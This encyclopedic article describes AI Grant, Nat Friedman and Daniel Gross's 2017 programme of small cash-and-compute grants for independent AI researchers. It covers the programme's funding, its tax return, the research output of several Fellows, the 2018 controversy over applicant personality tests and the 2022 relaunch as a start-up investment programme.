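# AI Grant (2017): Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's small grants for independent AI research

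## How the grants began and who paid for them, April to November 2017

AI Grant funds people working on artificial intelligence (AI). The software entrepreneur Nat Friedman started it in April 2017, and by July he was running it with Daniel Gross, an investor. It made 30 awards that year after two calls for applications, ten in the spring and 20 in the autumn. Each award included a few thousand dollars in cash, and the later ones added free computing worth much more. The founders called each recipient a Fellow, whether a person or a team, and took no shares in return. Since 2022 Friedman and Gross have also used the name for a programme that invests in start-ups on quite different terms.

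Nearly every public figure about the 2017 grants comes from the two founders. Even the programme's tax return for that year carries Friedman's signature.

### The founders and the shortage they had in mind

Friedman came to the project from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing him in *Nat Friedman*, said he had started and sold two companies, Ximian and Xamarin. Microsoft bought Xamarin, which made tools for writing phone apps, in 2016. Friedman was working at Microsoft when he announced the first grants, and he kept that job. Gross also kept his job as a partner at Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in very young companies, where he ran the AI programme.

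Gross explained in April 2018 why he spent his spare time on AI Grant. Writing as danicgross in *Show HN*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, he told a sceptic that he liked talking to AI researchers. He also said that Y Combinator had changed his life by accepting him at 18, when he had no credentials. He had since taken an interest in systems that find promising outsiders, and wondered whether one could work for research ideas as Y Combinator's did for companies. He wrote this a year after the first call, but it fits what he and Friedman had posted in 2017.

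Outsiders mostly lacked money and machines. Researchers usually train neural networks, programs that learn from examples, on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once. University laboratories and large companies own GPUs or have a budget for renting them, but someone with a side project has to buy one or pay a cloud provider by the hour. Gross thought academic grants were little help because the applications took days and only a select few could apply.

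Cloud providers did give computing away, but commenters in the same Hacker News thread disagreed about how easily an individual could get it. One, mv4, pointed out that Google gave free credits to start-ups. Another, chasedehan, replied that Google's programme seemed to admit only applicants already backed by an accelerator or a venture capital fund. More convincingly, mv4 argued that free tools such as TensorFlow came with well-documented models, and that a consumer GPU was enough to get practical results from them. That is true of small experiments, but less so when a model doesn't fit on one card or when the same network has to be trained many times with different settings. The people with most to gain from AI Grant were therefore a fairly narrow group whose projects had outgrown their home computers and who had no institution to turn to.

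### The first round

Friedman (2017) announced the first grants on his blog on 11 April, offering five of $5,000 each for open-source work in AI. He wrote that after graduating from MIT he had wanted to work on open source but had no money, and that the grants were for people now in the same position.

Six days later Friedman had a sponsor, the venture capital firm Floodgate, and the five grants became ten. *AI Grant*, from the funding directory Superscout, cites Friedman's later announcement in attributing the extra money to Ann Miura-Ko, a partner at Floodgate. It is unclear whether she or the firm paid, since Friedman thanked Floodgate in April and credited Miura-Ko in May. The amount is also uncertain, but five more grants at $5,000 each would come to $25,000, leaving Friedman to pay the other $25,000 himself.

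A programmer going by xperroni copied the terms to the website Code Project in a forum post, *AIGrant*. Individuals and teams could apply with an existing or planned project, whether code or data, as long as they contributed the result to open source. Friedman promised to be open-minded about what counted as AI. The deadline was 30 April, less than three weeks after the first announcement, and Friedman was still adding benefits for the winners two days before it.

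Friedman announced the ten Fellows on 30 May, a month after the deadline. AI Grant's list of winning projects ranges from simulating quantum systems to generating puns with a neural network.

The founders described the money as coming with no strings attached, meaning that the giver takes no equity, has no claim on the results and requires no report. Investors usually want shares in a company, and a research council usually wants a budget and an account of how the recipient spent the money. Gross told Hacker News that the money was "literally a gift" and that any intellectual property belonged to the Fellow. Jordi Pons, a Fellow who works on audio datasets, said in the same thread that AI Grant had asked him only for his opinion and some help with the programme in return.

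The first round had one condition, that Fellows open-source their work, which was a mild restriction for people who meant to publish anyway. The lack of required reports matters more to anyone judging the grants afterwards, because a Fellow could spend the $5,000 on rent, a graphics card or something unrelated to the project without having to tell anyone.

### The second round and the "distributed AI research lab"

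In late July 2017, Gross and Friedman (2017) presented AI Grant to Hacker News in *Show HN* as a "non-profit, distributed AI research lab". They wanted to reach people with a side project or an idea they couldn't stop thinking about, and to fund work that might otherwise not happen. They said the form should take less than five minutes. They did not repeat the open-source condition, and asked only that Fellows do their best work on whatever interested them. Gross added that AI Grant was a side project of his and Friedman's and had nothing to do with Y Combinator.

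Fellows of the AI Grant "lab" stayed where they were and worked on what they had proposed. Unlike a conventional research lab, AI Grant did not employ them, house them, or have a say in what they studied. They shared the funding, an introduction to one another, and access to experts. The July offer included a question session with researchers at Google and with Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla and previously a researcher at OpenAI. Gross reported that by the following spring the programme also had chatrooms and group video calls, and that the long-term aim was an online community of people helping one another with side projects.

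AI Grant described itself in similar terms in its tax return for 2017, which the website Siviq reproduces in *AI Grant*. It called itself a "de-centralized AI research lab" that offered funding, community and mentorship. The return lists Friedman as director and Gross as secretary, both unpaid and each reporting half an hour of work a week. On those figures, AI Grant looks more like a very small foundation than a research lab. It is hard to tell how much the community side amounted to, because the founders said what they offered but nobody has published how many Fellows came to the sessions or whether any of them worked together as a result.

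The founders had outside help finding and choosing applicants. Jean, a reviewer for the programme, posted *AI Grant announcement* on the forum of OpenNMT, a free toolkit for machine translation, inviting users to apply for one of 20 grants by 25 August. Jean hoped to see projects that built on OpenNMT. This was a sensible way to reach good candidates, but it also meant that the pool depended partly on which forums the reviewers happened to read.

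In a second *Show HN* in early November, Gross and Friedman (2017) reported nearly 1,000 applications and named 20 new Fellows, a success rate of about 2%. The subjects included robotics, language processing, biology, physics and dataset collection, and the applicants ranged from "world-class Google researchers to high school students". The founders explained their purpose by recalling that Einstein had been a patent clerk, and wrote that the weirdest and best research ideas often come from outsiders. The rules did not exclude AI insiders such as Google researchers, and the founders did not say whether being an outsider counted in an applicant's favour.

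Friedman and Gross did not give the number of reviewers, the selection criteria, or any scoring method in either July or November. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, while half an hour a week from each founder comes to 52 hours a year in total. Either other people did much of the reading or the half-hour listed on the form was nominal. Friedman did deal with some applicants himself. In the 2018 thread, a user called crankylinuxuser, who had proposed an unusual 3D scanner in an earlier round, described a good discussion with him about why the approach fell outside the grant's scope, and found him respectful and sincere.

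### What a second-round Fellow received

Between the first and second rounds, the cash in each grant fell from $5,000 to $2,500 and the number of awards doubled to 20, so the nominal cash total stayed at $50,000. The second round also added credits from four companies. Gross and Friedman set out the package in July. The totals for all 20 Fellows are the amounts per Fellow multiplied by 20.

| Source | What each Fellow received | Face value per Fellow | For 20 Fellows |
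|---|---|---|---|
| AI Grant | Cash | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Google | Compute Engine credits | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| CrowdFlower | Data-labelling credits | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Scale | Data-labelling credits | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| FloydHub | 250 hours on a Tesla K80 GPU | No price given | 5,000 hours |

Compute credits are a prepaid balance that can be spent only on renting a cloud provider's computers and can't be withdrawn. If a GPU cost one dollar an hour to rent, $20,000 would keep one running continuously for more than two years. FloydHub, a small company that rented out GPUs for training, instead gave a fixed amount of time, enough for about ten days of continuous work. With data-labelling credits, a Fellow could send a dataset to CrowdFlower or Scale and pay from the balance to have workers tag images, text and other material so that a neural network could learn from it.

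Excluding the FloydHub hours, the credits had a face value of $26,000 per Fellow, a little over ten times the cash. Their total face value for the round was $520,000, but the non-profit's income for 2017 was only $75,000, so the companies must have donated the credits or sold them for very little.

The face value of such a gift overstates what it costs the giver and often what it is worth to the recipient. A cloud provider with spare machines gives up much less than $20,000 when it issues $20,000 of credits, and it may gain a customer who has learned to use its system. For a Fellow whose project didn't involve training large networks, the grant was in effect $2,500. Two people in the 2018 thread said they couldn't use that much credit. One of them, pjrule, thought most AI side projects needed far less than $30,000 of resources, and suggested a second tier with about $3,000 in Google credits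 so that more people could have some. Gross called this a great idea. He also said that GPU time was a big deal for many researchers and that most earlier Fellows had put theirs to good use, though he gave no figures.

Commenters also questioned the companies' motives. mv4 suspected that Google wanted to be the platform on which people built AI and that CrowdFlower wanted a place in the same process. Another commenter, laythea, asked what return the sponsors expected. Gross answered that AI Grant was a non-profit and that Fellows owned their work. This answered the fear that somebody would take the results, but not mv4's point that the sponsors wanted customers, which they could gain without owning any intellectual property. In May 2017, CrowdFlower had announced its own $1 million challenge for AI projects, with eight awards, according to insideHPC's *CrowdFlower Announces First Round Winners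 of $1 Million AI For Everyone Challenge* (2017). Its chief executive, Robin Bordoli, said that AI's potential depended on the quantity and quality of training data. CrowdFlower's business was producing that data. Such a commercial interest didn't make the credits less useful to Fellows who needed them, and it helps explain how two people working in their spare time could offer so much.

### The cash and the tax return

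Little is documented about who supplied the cash for the second round. The founders did not name a successor to Floodgate in their July post. AI Grant reported $75,000 in contributions for 2017 on its tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, but did not identify the donors.

According to the return, AI Grant was a corporation. Siviq lists it under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which covers "social welfare" organisations. These organisations are exempt from income tax, but donors can't normally deduct their gifts, as they could with a charity under section 501(c)(3), so whoever gave the $75,000 probably didn't do it for the tax relief. AI Grant had almost no running costs. It reported $200 in fees to outside contractors and $15 in bank charges, and ended the year with $2,802.

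The remaining $71,983 went out in grants. AI Grant's return lists the sum as a single item, with "various" for the recipients and a date of 28 November 2017, less than four weeks after the founders named the second group of Fellows. The sum is $21,983 more than the $50,000 needed for the twenty advertised awards of $2,500. Late payments to first-round Fellows might account for part of the difference, although it is not a multiple of $5,000. Some teams may also have received more than one share, since AI Grant names 40 people in its list of 30 awards. The return has no breakdown that would confirm either explanation.

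In April 2018 Gross wrote that AI Grant had given "over $100,000 to 30 teams". The advertised awards, ten of $5,000 and 20 of $2,500, total exactly $100,000. But the corporation began 2017 with no assets, and its first return dated all its grants to November, so the $50,000 for the spring round probably went directly from Friedman and Floodgate to the Fellows. Adding that to the $71,983 gives $121,983, which would make "over $100,000" literally true.

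## What the thirty funded projects produced

AI Grant lists 30 projects by its research Fellows, with a line on what each Fellow planned to do. The list has no dates, but the first ten entries are probably the spring awards and the other 20 the autumn ones. The table assigns rounds on that assumption and groups the projects roughly by field.

| Field | Fellows | Project | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
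| Software | Kevin Kwok | Fast deep learning in the web browser | Spring |
| Software | Manasi Vartak | Managing machine-learning models | Spring |
| Software | Radim Rehurek | Adding recent research methods to gensim | Autumn |
| Software | Byron Knoll | cmix, which compresses files with deep learning | Autumn |
| Software | Jake Bian | "Firebug, for deep learning" | Autumn |
| Data | Jordi Pons | Freesound Datasets | Spring |
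| Data | Natalia Mykhaylova | Data and algorithms for public-health sensors | Spring |
| Data | Hannah Davis | Scenery that evokes different emotions | Autumn |
| Physics | Oliver Hennigh | Predicting steady fluid flow | Spring |
| Physics | Juan Carrasquilla | Simulating many-body quantum systems | Spring |
| Physics | Brian Nord | Modelling strong gravitational lensing | Autumn |
| Physics | Kaden Hazzard | Predicting quantum dynamics | Autumn |
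| Medicine | Patrick Slade | Modelling human movement for rehabilitation | Spring |
| Medicine | Mark Wronkiewicz, Majid Mirbagheri, Nicholas Foti | Simulating brain activity | Spring |
| Medicine | Samuel Lee, Neal Jean, Tracey Hong, Feiya Shao, Bob Zheng | Detecting child abuse in X-rays | Autumn |
| Medicine | Darius Barušauskas | Helping doctors read stroke scans | Autumn |
| Medicine | David Koes | Checking how drugs dock | Autumn |
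| Medicine | Ariel Kanevsky | Detecting abnormal blood flow in tissue transfers | Autumn |
| Medicine | Tejpal Virdi, John Guibas, Peter Li | Artificial training data that protects privacy | Autumn |
| Art | Liam Patrick Atkinson | Generating puns | Spring |
| Art | Flora Ponjou Tasse | Turning sketches into 3D objects | Autumn |
| Art | A. Mira Chung, Hooyeon Lee | Generating art for video games | Autumn |
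| Art | Sarah Newman | Thought experiments about human values and AI | Autumn |
| AI methods | Russell Kaplan, Christopher Sauer | A game-playing agent that takes advice in English | Spring |
| AI methods | Zbigniew Wojna | Detecting small objects in images | Autumn |
| AI methods | Alex Wang | Protection from face recognition | Autumn |
| AI methods | Aidan Gomez | Cracking ciphers | Autumn |
| AI methods | Ranjay Krishna | Finding objects and relationships in video | Autumn |
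| AI methods | Daniel Soudry | Predicting another network's error | Autumn |
| AI methods | Ekta Prashnani | Measuring image quality as people see it | Autumn |

### Were they outsiders?

Many of the people AI Grant chose were well established, although the founders said they wanted to find and fund outsiders. AI Grant describes Wojna as a co-author of Inception-v3, a well-known image-recognition network, and calls Rehurek's gensim "hugely popular". Gomez, at the University of Toronto, had already co-written *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Kaplan and Sauer were at Stanford, Prashnani was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Pons was in a music technology group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

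Virdi, Guibas and Li, who gave their affiliation as Henry M. Gunn High School in Palo Alto, fit the description much better. In Gross and Friedman's thread of April 2018, a commenter called pycassa asked how many earlier Fellows were promising outsiders. Of the six projects discussed in detail here, one came from such outsiders.

The claim is more convincing if "outsider" includes people from other disciplines, since 11 of the 30 projects applied AI to physics or medicine. Being at a university also doesn't guarantee a student $20,000 of computing. Still, most of these six teams already had colleagues, supervisors or other funders, so it is harder to tell what AI Grant added.

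### Two papers that credit AI Grant

A paper that was public before an award can't be a result of it. An acknowledgment of AI Grant in a later paper is decent evidence that the grant helped, but doesn't show how much. A missing acknowledgment is only weak evidence that it didn't help, since Fellows didn't have to report to AI Grant. Prashnani and Gomez thanked AI Grant in print.

In *PieAPP* (2018), Prashnani, Cai and colleagues set out to compute how different a distorted image looks from the original to a human viewer. Pixel-by-pixel comparison measures this poorly. Earlier researchers had trained networks on quality scores from volunteers, but people don't give such scores consistently. Prashnani and colleagues instead showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two distorted versions of an image and asked which was closer to the original.

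Their network assigns an error to each version, s_A and s_B. A standard formula for paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model, then predicts the share of people who will prefer version A:

p_AB = 1 / (1 + e^(s_A − s_B))

If the network assigns equal errors to two distorted images, A and B, it predicts that 50% of people will prefer A. In one example it assigned errors of 2.541 to A and 0.520 to B, which predicts that 11.7% will prefer A. The actual figure was 12%, and 13 other methods picked the wrong image. Training adjusts the network until the predicted shares match the observed ones. The network can then rate a single distorted image against its original, even though no person supplied error scores for training.

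The dataset had 200 original images and 75 kinds of distortion, 31 of which the team reserved for testing. On test pairs where people had a clear preference, PieAPP's error rate was 9.25%, compared with 24.85% for the best earlier method. Much of the improvement came from the data and training method. When Prashnani and colleagues retrained the earlier method's network with their own procedure, they closed roughly two thirds of the gap in rank correlation across all test pairs. On two older datasets, PieAPP's network matched or only slightly outperformed its rivals.

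The team thanked the US National Science Foundation for two grants and AI Grant for a "Fall 2017" award to Prashnani. AI Grant's $2,500 in cash can't have covered much of the work. Workers compared 62,280 pairs, with 40 answers for each, so the cash comes to a tenth of a cent for each of about 2.5 million answers. The data-labelling credits were for CrowdFlower and Scale, not Mechanical Turk. The final training run took two days on a single GPU. The Google credits may have helped with earlier experiments, but the paper doesn't list what each funder paid for.

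Gomez's project used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by using the discriminator's output, ideally until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

*Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (Gomez, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CipherGAN, a system adapted from CycleGAN, which has two generators. One generator learned to turn ordinary text into cipher text, and the other learned to turn it back. Training penalised them when a passage that had gone through both came back changed. CipherGAN therefore needed samples of English and of enciphered text, but not the same message in both forms.

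GANs had worked much better on images than on text. A real word is a single item from a vocabulary, while a generator produces a probability for every word in it. A discriminator can identify generated text from that difference alone, without learning whether the words are right, and the generator then learns nothing useful. Gomez and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers that changed slightly during training, and turned the generator's output into a weighted average of those lists. They also penalised abrupt changes in the discriminator's response. Before they added that penalty, about three in four training runs failed.

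Gomez and colleagues tested CipherGAN on a shift cipher, which moves every item the same distance through the vocabulary, and on the Vigenère cipher, which varies the distance according to a repeating key. With a vocabulary of 200 words, it mapped 98.7% of items correctly for the shift cipher and 75.7% for Vigenère. Simple frequency analysis, which matches common symbols to common words, got 44.3% right on the same Vigenère text even with the key, which CipherGAN did not have. Neither cipher protects anything today, and CipherGAN had unlimited cipher text to learn from, which many older code-breaking programs did not. Gomez and colleagues were more interested in translation, since one can treat a foreign language as an enciphered version of one's own. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018), by another group, reports a slightly higher Vigenère score of 77.2% on the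 same test.

Gomez and colleagues wrote that AI Grant had made the work possible, but a first version of their paper probably existed before the grant was publicly announced. They presented the paper at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference that required initial submissions by 27 October 2017. Gross and Friedman announced the autumn Fellows on 2 November. The team may have heard privately before then, and ICLR let authors revise their papers, so the grant could have paid for later experiments.

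### Two papers that came before the awards

Kaplan and Sauer had already built their prototype when they won a grant. They and Alexander Sosa posted *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* on 18 April 2017, a week after Friedman announced the first grants and six weeks before he named the Fellows.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. This works badly in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before earning any points. A well-known earlier program, the Deep Q-Network, scored nothing after 200 hours of play. Kaplan and colleagues gave their agent a list of English instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key", and rewarded it for completing each one.

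The team first trained a network to detect whether a pair of screen images matched an instruction, using 15,000 frames from their own games. The network turned the images and the instruction into two lists of numbers, and the instruction counted as complete when their dot product was positive. The agent then played the game, and each time the network detected a completed instruction, the agent received a small reward and the next instruction. The network also worked in a room that the team had left out of its training data, so it hadn't merely memorised positions on the screen.

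After 10 million frames the agent scored 500, while the best of seven other methods scored 76.4. After 60 million it scored 3,500, beating the top score of 2,500 on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unequal, because only their agent had instructions. The instructions amounted to a walkthrough of the level. Another agent, which had no instructions but earned extra rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations, had scored 6,600 after 100 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues said they didn't have the resources for a run of that length.

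A grant could have paid for more training. Their baseline agent had processed over 200 million frames in 72 hours. Even if the instructed agent were five times slower, it would process 100 million frames in about a week. At a dollar an hour for a GPU, $5,000 would cover many such runs. AI Grant describes the funded project as building and open-sourcing an agent based on the prototype, so the money could also have paid for time to tidy and publish the code. AI Grant's entry for the project links to a paper but to no later result. Other researchers pursued the idea on the same game in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), training on 160,000 pairs of actions and descriptions from 14 of the level's 24 rooms.

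The high school team also had a paper out before its award. Guibas, Virdi and Li first posted *Synthetic Medical Images from Dual Generative Adversarial Networks* in September 2017 and revised it the following January without mentioning AI Grant. They wanted to make artificial medical images that researchers could share without compromising patients' privacy. Their example was the retina, where doctors look for signs of diabetic damage.

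A single GAN produced images of retinas with poorly defined blood vessels, so they used one GAN to draw a map of the vessels and a second to colour it in to look like a photograph. They then trained a separate network on 50 artificial image pairs to trace vessels, and compared it with one trained on real images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on artificial images scored 0.8877 and the one trained on real images scored 0.8988.

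That is a good result for three school students, but it doesn't show that the images were realistic or private. On a statistical measure of difference, the artificial images were 4.759 away from the real ones, while two random halves of the real set were 0.0004 apart. Guibas and colleagues took the larger number as a sign that the GANs weren't copying, but it could equally mean that the artificial images were unlike real retinas. They did not report trying to recover a patient's image from the system, which would have tested privacy more directly.

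*FundusGAN* (2025), which presents a newer method for generating retinal images, cites their paper. Researchers now also use diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. However, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Deep Features from Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025), there is still no standard way to check that an artificial medical image is anatomically accurate.

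### Two later results without credit

Wojna's grant was for detecting small objects. Fifteen months later, he and four co-authors published *Augmentation for small object detection* (Kisantal, Wojna and colleagues, 2019), which used COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. COCO defines a small object as one that covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. Small objects make up 41% of the objects in the training images but only 1.23% of the labelled area. The detector in the study, Mask R-CNN, starts from a grid of preset boxes and learns from the boxes that overlap an object. On average, a large object matched 2.54 boxes and a small one only 1, so the detector had fewer chances to learn about small objects.

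Kisantal and colleagues copied small objects in a photograph and pasted them elsewhere in the same picture, slightly resized and rotated, without covering anything. Training a detector on the original and altered pictures together raised the accuracy score for outlining small objects from 0.113 to 0.124, a relative gain of 9.7%, and the score for locating them with boxes by 7.1%. Large objects did slightly worse and the overall scores hardly changed, so the method suits tasks where small objects are particularly important, such as finding cars in satellite images. Training on only the altered pictures made results worse, apparently because the detector learned to recognise the pasting. *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection* (2021) includes the technique but cautions that adding data this way takes more computing.

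The paper's subject matches Wojna's grant and its date allows for a connection, but it has no acknowledgements. It may have come out of the grant, or out of work that Wojna and his colleagues would have done anyway.

Of the six projects, Pons's has the longest documented use, but AI Grant's contribution to it is the hardest to isolate. Freesound is a website where people upload recordings under licences that permit reuse. Pons and his colleagues in Barcelona wanted to turn it into labelled data for teaching computers to recognise everyday sounds. *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels* (Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues, 2018) describes an early portion of 11,073 clips in 41 categories, which the team prepared for a public competition. They used uploaders' tags to guess what each clip contained, then asked volunteers and researchers to listen and confirm. They generally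 kept showing a clip to new listeners until two agreed.

The full dataset, *FSD50K* (Fonseca, Favory and colleagues, 2020), followed two years later. It contained 51,197 clips, or 108 hours of sound, with labels from 200 classes. Google's AudioSet had about 2.1 million clips, but it depended on YouTube videos that Google couldn't redistribute. When the Barcelona group tried to download AudioSet's test clips in May 2020, more than a tenth were no longer available. Anyone could copy and keep FSD50K's recordings, so researchers could continue testing their systems on the same sounds.

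*Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) describes training data that other researchers built partly from FSD50K's recordings, and *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) uses FSD50K as a benchmark. Pons, however, was one of five people who wrote the 2020 paper and one of seven who wrote the 2018 paper. The group thanked the European Union, Google and Nvidia, among others, but not AI Grant. Pons's $5,000 may have helped at an early stage, but a university group with several larger backers could probably have finished the dataset without it.

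### Software tools and the other projects

Software is harder to date than a paper because developers can keep changing it for years. Kwok's library ran neural networks quickly in a browser by using WebGL, a standard that gives web pages access to a computer's graphics chip. Vartak's system managed the machine-learning models that pile up as researchers try different data and settings. Koes was working on docking, which predicts how a candidate drug fits into a protein so that chemists can narrow down what to test.

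Rehurek and Knoll already had working software, so the popularity of their programs doesn't show what the grants achieved. Rehurek's Gensim finds recurring topics in large collections of documents, and he proposed adding methods from recent research papers. Knoll's cmix uses neural networks to make files smaller. AI Grant doesn't report which features its money paid for in any of the five tools, or which tools their authors still maintain.

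Two of the remaining projects, a small part of a general programme, dealt directly with AI's effects on society. Newman proposed a series of thought experiments about human values in imagined futures with AI, and Wang proposed an AI system to protect people from face recognition.

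## The 2018 round, its critics, and what the name was used for later

Gross and Friedman opened a third round on 5 April 2018 with another Hacker News post, titled "AI Grant – Get $2,500 for your AI project in minutes". They offered $2,500 in cash and over $25,000 in credits, much as they had the previous autumn, but no longer included time on FloydHub's GPUs. *AIGrant batch 3 with OpenNMT?*, a post on the translation toolkit's forum, gave the deadline as 14 April, so applicants had nine days. Nobody replied to a commenter, mendeza, who asked how many grants there would be.

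The words "in minutes" caused much of the criticism that followed. In July 2017 the founders had said that the form took less than five minutes. In 2018 they said it took under an hour, but that estimate left out two tests that appeared only after applicants had described their projects: a 10-minute personality questionnaire and a 20-minute "brain teaser". One user, hbcondo714, had spent a few hours on the application before finding them. Another, tomkinson, counted 100 personality questions and ten preliminary puzzles, then quit at the 20-minute spatial reasoning test.

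### The argument over the tests

Gross immediately accepted the complaint about time. He thanked hbcondo714, agreed that the founders should have mentioned the tests at the start, and promised to fix it. But tomkinson objected more to the lack of candour than to the half hour, and called it a "dark design pattern", meaning an interface that steers people into something they would otherwise refuse. Someone who has already spent an evening on a form is less likely to abandon it on reaching a request for something personal.

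DrNuke compared the application to a lottery ticket with a 1–2% chance of winning. That estimate is about right if the third round resembled the second. A 2% chance of $2,500 is worth $50, which is poor pay for several hours' work, but the credits would add about $500 to the expected value for someone who could use them all.

The complaint about privacy was more serious. WoodenChair pointed out that the results might suggest a personality disorder or a low IQ, that AI Grant would hold them alongside applicants' other details, and that its website had no clear privacy policy covering them. WoodenChair also asked why the founders would collect the scores if they weren't going to use them. Another commenter, misnome, brought up Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had just been in the news for exploiting Facebook data gathered through a personality quiz. Someone else asked about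 GDPR, the European data protection law due to take effect the following month.

Gross told other commenters that AI Grant would not sell the applications and that anyone could skip the personality test, but the form read "you're required to complete this section to submit your application". He didn't reply to WoodenChair or to the question about GDPR. His assurances were probably sincere, but they didn't cover how long AI Grant would keep the scores or who could see them.

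He was clearer about who owned the research. When YetAnotherNick asked whether the founders had any other interest in the scheme, especially its data, he repeated that AI Grant had no rights to anything Fellows produced, and said the same of the datasets they used. He didn't reply when YetAnotherNick then asked what Y Combinator, Google or any other third party expected from it. Two Fellows vouched for the programme. Pons, whom AI Grant had asked for little in return, valued the extra visibility as well as the money. Prashnani wrote that there was no catch, and that the grant had been one of the easiest and fastest ways to get resources for research. Both accounts are good evidence of how AI Grant treated its winners, but they don't settle the privacy complaint, which was mostly about the people who would hand over their scores and get nothing.

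Commenters also disagreed about whether such tests could find good researchers. dvh, who described the brain teaser as a full IQ test, imagined sorting 100,000 applicants by score and reading only the top 1%. sigi45 thought research took more stamina than IQ. dsacco defended IQ tests as reliable measures of cognitive ability but accepted that employers could misuse them as a filter.

Gross said that none of this applied yet, because he and Friedman were choosing Fellows by reading their project descriptions. The tests were an experiment for a time when there might be too many applications to read. If all the Fellows did terribly, the founders would know that the test was bad, and if they all did well on one question, that question might help the founders find more people like them.

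That experiment could show only whether the test results matched the reviewers' choices. To learn whether the test identified good researchers, the founders would have had to follow both Fellows and rejected applicants for years, and they didn't require reports from the Fellows. The sample was also small, with perhaps 20 Fellows. Of the 100 personality questions, about five would separate the Fellows from everyone else by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Gross and Friedman do not appear to have published any results.

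### Thirty awards, 36 individuals and 40 names

They do not appear to have named any third-round Fellows either. AI Grant's current list, *grants for open source projects*, has 30 "prior grants", the same number as in the first two rounds, and three later ones to open-source developers. The founders may have made no awards in 2018, or made some and never added them to the list.

The founders' own count is inconclusive. In mid-2023 the AI Grant website said that the original programme had funded "36 individuals", but the list of 30 awards names 40. The most likely explanation is that the count came from an old or incomplete list. The first 28 entries each link to a video or a paper, and together they name exactly 36 people. The last two entries, for the high school team and Prashnani, have no links and name the other four. The founders may instead have meant 36 awards, which would leave six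 for the third round, but then "individuals" would have to mean teams.

### Pioneer and a different kind of fellowship

Gross said on Hacker News in April that he hoped to run a few more rounds but didn't know when. Both founders soon took on other work. In August 2018, Gross started Pioneer, a fund and remote accelerator that looked for talented, ambitious people around the world. In October, Friedman became chief executive of GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft had bought.

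Pioneer pursued much of what Gross had said he wanted from AI Grant. In the April thread, he said he limited the grants to AI because a narrow focus made for a better product. He also said that he would expand in time and that the approach might speed up almost all areas of research. Four months later, he was looking for overlooked people without restricting the search to AI. It is reasonable to see Pioneer as the successor to AI Grant's search, but there is no public statement that it replaced AI Grant or that Gross used the 2018 test results in designing it.

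Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, took almost the opposite approach. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes the program's first class, announced in May 2018.

| | AI Grant, third round | Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Anyone online | Doctoral students in machine learning |
| Awards | Number not announced | Seven, from more than 180 applicants |
| Value of each | $2,500, plus over $25,000 in credits | About $178,000 over five years |
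| Basis for selection | Project description | Academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, interest in AI's long-term effects |
| Contact between Fellows | Chatrooms and video calls | Gatherings once or twice a year |

The value of each fellowship is an average. Open Philanthropy estimates the total at $1,245,000, which could change with tuition costs and exchange rates. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists $1,135,000 for the same seven students in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

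On the higher figure, the money for seven students would have paid the cash part of nearly 500 AI Grant awards. The better use of the money depends on what is holding a researcher back. A few thousand dollars and some GPU time can get a side project past the limits of a home computer, but they can't support someone for years of work on a hard question. Open Philanthropy was paying for those years of work, and it didn't try to find unknown researchers. One of its students, Noam Brown, had already built Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and another, Chris Maddison, had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project.

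Open Philanthropy thought AI might change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution had, probably for the better but with serious risks. It chose students who wanted to put those long-term effects at the centre of their work, and gave them "a broad mandate" to decide what to study within that focus. AI Grant had no such aim for the research it funded. When someone asked whether theoretical work qualified, Gross said it only had to be useful to other humans, "Or AGIs", and added that he was mostly kidding. Open Philanthropy ran its fellowship until at least 2022, when it chose 11 students.

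### From grants to investments

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Friedman and Gross relaunched AI Grant as a programme for start-ups. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison, the payment company's chief executive, recalled that the two had noticed incredible breakthroughs in AI but hardly anyone focusing on products. Collison advised the programme, as did Karpathy, who had answered Fellows' questions in 2017.

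The name had become misleading. When the AI Grant website addressed whether the money was a grant or an investment, the founders wrote, "It is an investment". Each company received $250,000 on an uncapped SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). A SAFE gives the investor no shares at first, but converts into shares when the company next raises money at an agreed price. A cap would limit the company value used in that conversion. Without a cap or a discount, AI Grant paid the same price per share as the new investors. If they valued the company at $10 million including their own money, $250,000 would convert into 2.5% of it, and at $50 million into 0.5%. AI Grant could also claim better terms if the company later offered them to another SAFE investor.

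These terms are generous to founders, since a company that does well before its next round gives up very little, but the money is still an investment rather than a gift. The start-ups also received up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and smaller amounts from OpenAI, Cohere, Scale and others. Friedman and Gross put in $10 million, enough for 40 investments at the standard size, and invested it through a company, AI Grant LLC. Their first batch had 26 companies, including the search engine Perplexity and the code editor Cursor. Microsoft (2023) supported that batch and a second one the following summer.

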